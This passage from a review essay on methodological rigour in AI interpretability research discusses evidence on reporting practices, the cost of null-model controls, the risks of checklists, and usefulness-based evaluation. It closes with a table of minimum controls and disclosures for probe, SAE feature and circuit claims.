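Lan and colleagues cite MIAME and GRADE as evidence that guidelines work, but give no figures on whether either improved research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists registered reports among psychology's reforms, also without data on their effect. These precedents show that other fields found such rules workable enough to adopt, which is a weaker argument for them than evidence that they reduced false findings.

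### What is known about current practice

No one seems to have counted how often interpretability papers report null models, failure rates or corrections for multiple comparisons, and the closest surveys measure other things.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% of the papers claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, and 77% proposed a new method. Only 19% were about mechanistic interpretability. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between 70% and 96%. The survey recorded only what papers claimed and did not assess the quality of their tests.

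The same paper surveyed 34 people who had used explainability methods. Thirteen relied on sanity checks to evaluate their explanations, and eight either didn't evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

Lin and Liu read ten well-known interpretability papers and found no section on the assumptions behind causal claims in any of them. They found none in a further 30 papers, but the coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details of those, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. Some of the coding also looks too harsh. Completeness is one of the assumptions Lin and Liu list, and in the IOI study Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would break their completeness criterion. They reported that the circuit failed it, yet the audit records no falsifiability test for the study.

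An audit of published papers can also miss work that was done but never described. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), which examined how five papers report ablation tests of SAEs, acknowledges this limitation in its own results. But an unreported control is little more help than no control to a reader deciding whether to believe a paper.

Conference checklists already cover part of the problem. They commonly include an item on whether a paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers yes and mentions standard errors and significance tests. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), a paper on editing the facts stored in language models, reports no error bars because they are "not standard in the model-editing benchmark protocol". That answer is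 honest, but the standard would never change if every author reasoned this way. The item also doesn't cover null models or the number of components searched.

Replication is beginning to get more organised. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies. *Mechanist* (2026) uses 16 recent interpretability papers to test how reliably AI systems can carry out experiments. Its scores compare the AI systems, so a low score could reflect a badly run experiment rather than a false claim in the original paper.

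Less is known about the reports that laboratories publish with their models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 reports on open-weight language models. It found 73 claims of the kind it was looking for, such as that a design choice improved the model, and only 19 had a controlled test. Four of the reports described more than one training run or gave the spread across runs. This suggests that developers' reports often lack controls, but the claims were not about interpretability.

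The best evidence on system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, is Karvonen and colleagues' remark that most of Anthropic's case studies lack a comparison with simply reading the transcript. These sources don't include a count of how many system cards from 2026 report null models, failures or corrections.

### Cost at frontier scale

Controls that take minutes on GPT-2 small may take too much compute on the largest models. Mueller and colleagues found that patching edges one at a time became impractical as models grew, and the largest model in their benchmark has only eight billion parameters. Lan and colleagues accept that exhaustive checks on frontier models would be too expensive and don't claim to have a solution. Strict rules could also favour large laboratories, which can most easily afford to follow them.

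*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many null models take little compute, and that researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already saved. This is a good answer for probes, but a proper null for an SAE or a transcoder usually requires training another one.

A researcher with a limited budget could train one null SAE for a single layer, or run the control on a smaller model. One null run can't give a p-value below 0.5, but it does show whether the real score is far above the null score or barely different. The expense is a reason not to require 20 null runs for every claim, but a researcher who ran none should still say so in the paper.

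### Checklists and false confidence

A completed checklist can make a weak study look rigorous. The imaginary medical study passed checks on its data, its baselines and even a small replication, but still measured the wrong thing. The explanation "A alone" would pass all three safeguards even though it is false. Once reviewers expect a section on assumptions, authors will learn to write one that commits them to nothing, a risk Lin and Liu acknowledge.

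An accurate "yes" on a reporting checklist can still hide an error. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* describes two faults in its own software that changed published numbers. In one, adding an unrelated calculation silently altered the confidence intervals. In the other, changing one feature in the pool made the program draw an almost entirely different sample. A reviewer who checked only whether the paper had confidence intervals would not have noticed either fault.

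Lan and colleagues respond that guidelines should be one consideration among several and never a certificate of correctness. That is sensible, but hurried readers may treat them as a certificate anyway. A better protection is to require information that someone can check. Readers can judge a result if a paper reports that "the probe scored 81%, and 20 randomised models scored between 69% and 78%", but they learn little from "we used a null model", which is easy to write.

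### Exploratory work

Setting standards too early can also entrench a poor measure. If the field had fixed its standards in 2022, it might have required papers to report average faithfulness under mean ablation, and researchers might have spent years optimising it. Later work showed how misleading both the average and the ablation can be. Reviewers also tend to treat recommendations as requirements, so they may reject a paper that reports an odd but promising observation because it doesn't meet them.

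*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them. Lan and colleagues want short guidelines that the community can revise, and they expect advice on general techniques such as activation patching to last even as specific tools change. If the guidelines are revised, two papers could follow different versions, so authors would need to state which one they used.

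The exemption is reasonable if it depends on the claim rather than on what the authors call the study. Otherwise, authors could qualify for it by calling their experiments exploratory and still claim in the abstract to have found the mechanism.

### Usefulness and better methods

Some researchers would rather judge explanations by what people can do with them. An engineer who uses a feature to fix a model's behaviour may not care whether it beats a null model at p < 0.05, and a statistically significant feature may be useless in practice. Sharkey and colleagues give this view some support, since they regard competitive performance on real tasks as the hardest test. They add that current tools have not shown consistent benefits in such tests.

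Usefulness still has to be measured, and users' impressions aren't enough to do that. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of 34 people said explainability methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The researchers cite earlier work in which people were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

Suppose analysts find the cause of a model's error in 50% of cases without a tool and 70% with an SAE's feature descriptions. A third group, given the descriptions shuffled among the features, finds it in 68%. The tool is useful, perhaps because it makes people look for longer, but it hardly matters whether the descriptions are right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a test of usefulness also needs a null and a measure of uncertainty. An engineer who claims only that the tool helps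 needs just the first comparison, but one who claims that it helps because the descriptions are right also needs the shuffled control.

Others expect better methods to make most of this reporting unnecessary. Wu, Tonin and Cevher removed some of the instability in circuits by correcting how a search method added up its gradients, which extra reporting could not have done. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the proposed improvements, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are already statistical remedies.

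Researchers disagree about whether methods are improving. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could advance without much theory because its results visibly improved, while explainability lacks a clear signal of progress. Mueller and colleagues see the differences between methods in their benchmark as evidence of real progress. Both can be right, because locating a circuit more accurately doesn't establish that anyone understands it better. The circuit results are persuasive largely because the random circuits did so badly, so controls are part of the evidence that methods have improved.

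### Minimum controls and disclosures

The table below combines these proposals with the controls described earlier, and no single proposal contains it in this form. An author who can't run one of the controls should say so and give the reason.

| Claim | Minimum controls | Minimum disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a property from the activations | The same probe on a randomised model; a control task, or labels shuffled by group | Layers and probe types tried; null scores; inputs on which the probe fails; whether an intervention shows that the network uses the property |
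| An SAE feature represents a concept | Descriptions of other, preferably similar, features; the same method on a randomised model or SAE; random directions of equal size if the claim is causal | Number of features searched; passages that fit the description but don't activate the feature; the SAE's reconstruction error |
| A circuit carries out a task | Random connected circuits of the same size; a second type of ablation; new inputs, including new templates | Results on individual inputs, including the worst; metric, corrupted inputs and settings tried; number of components tested and any correction; rival explanations that remain |
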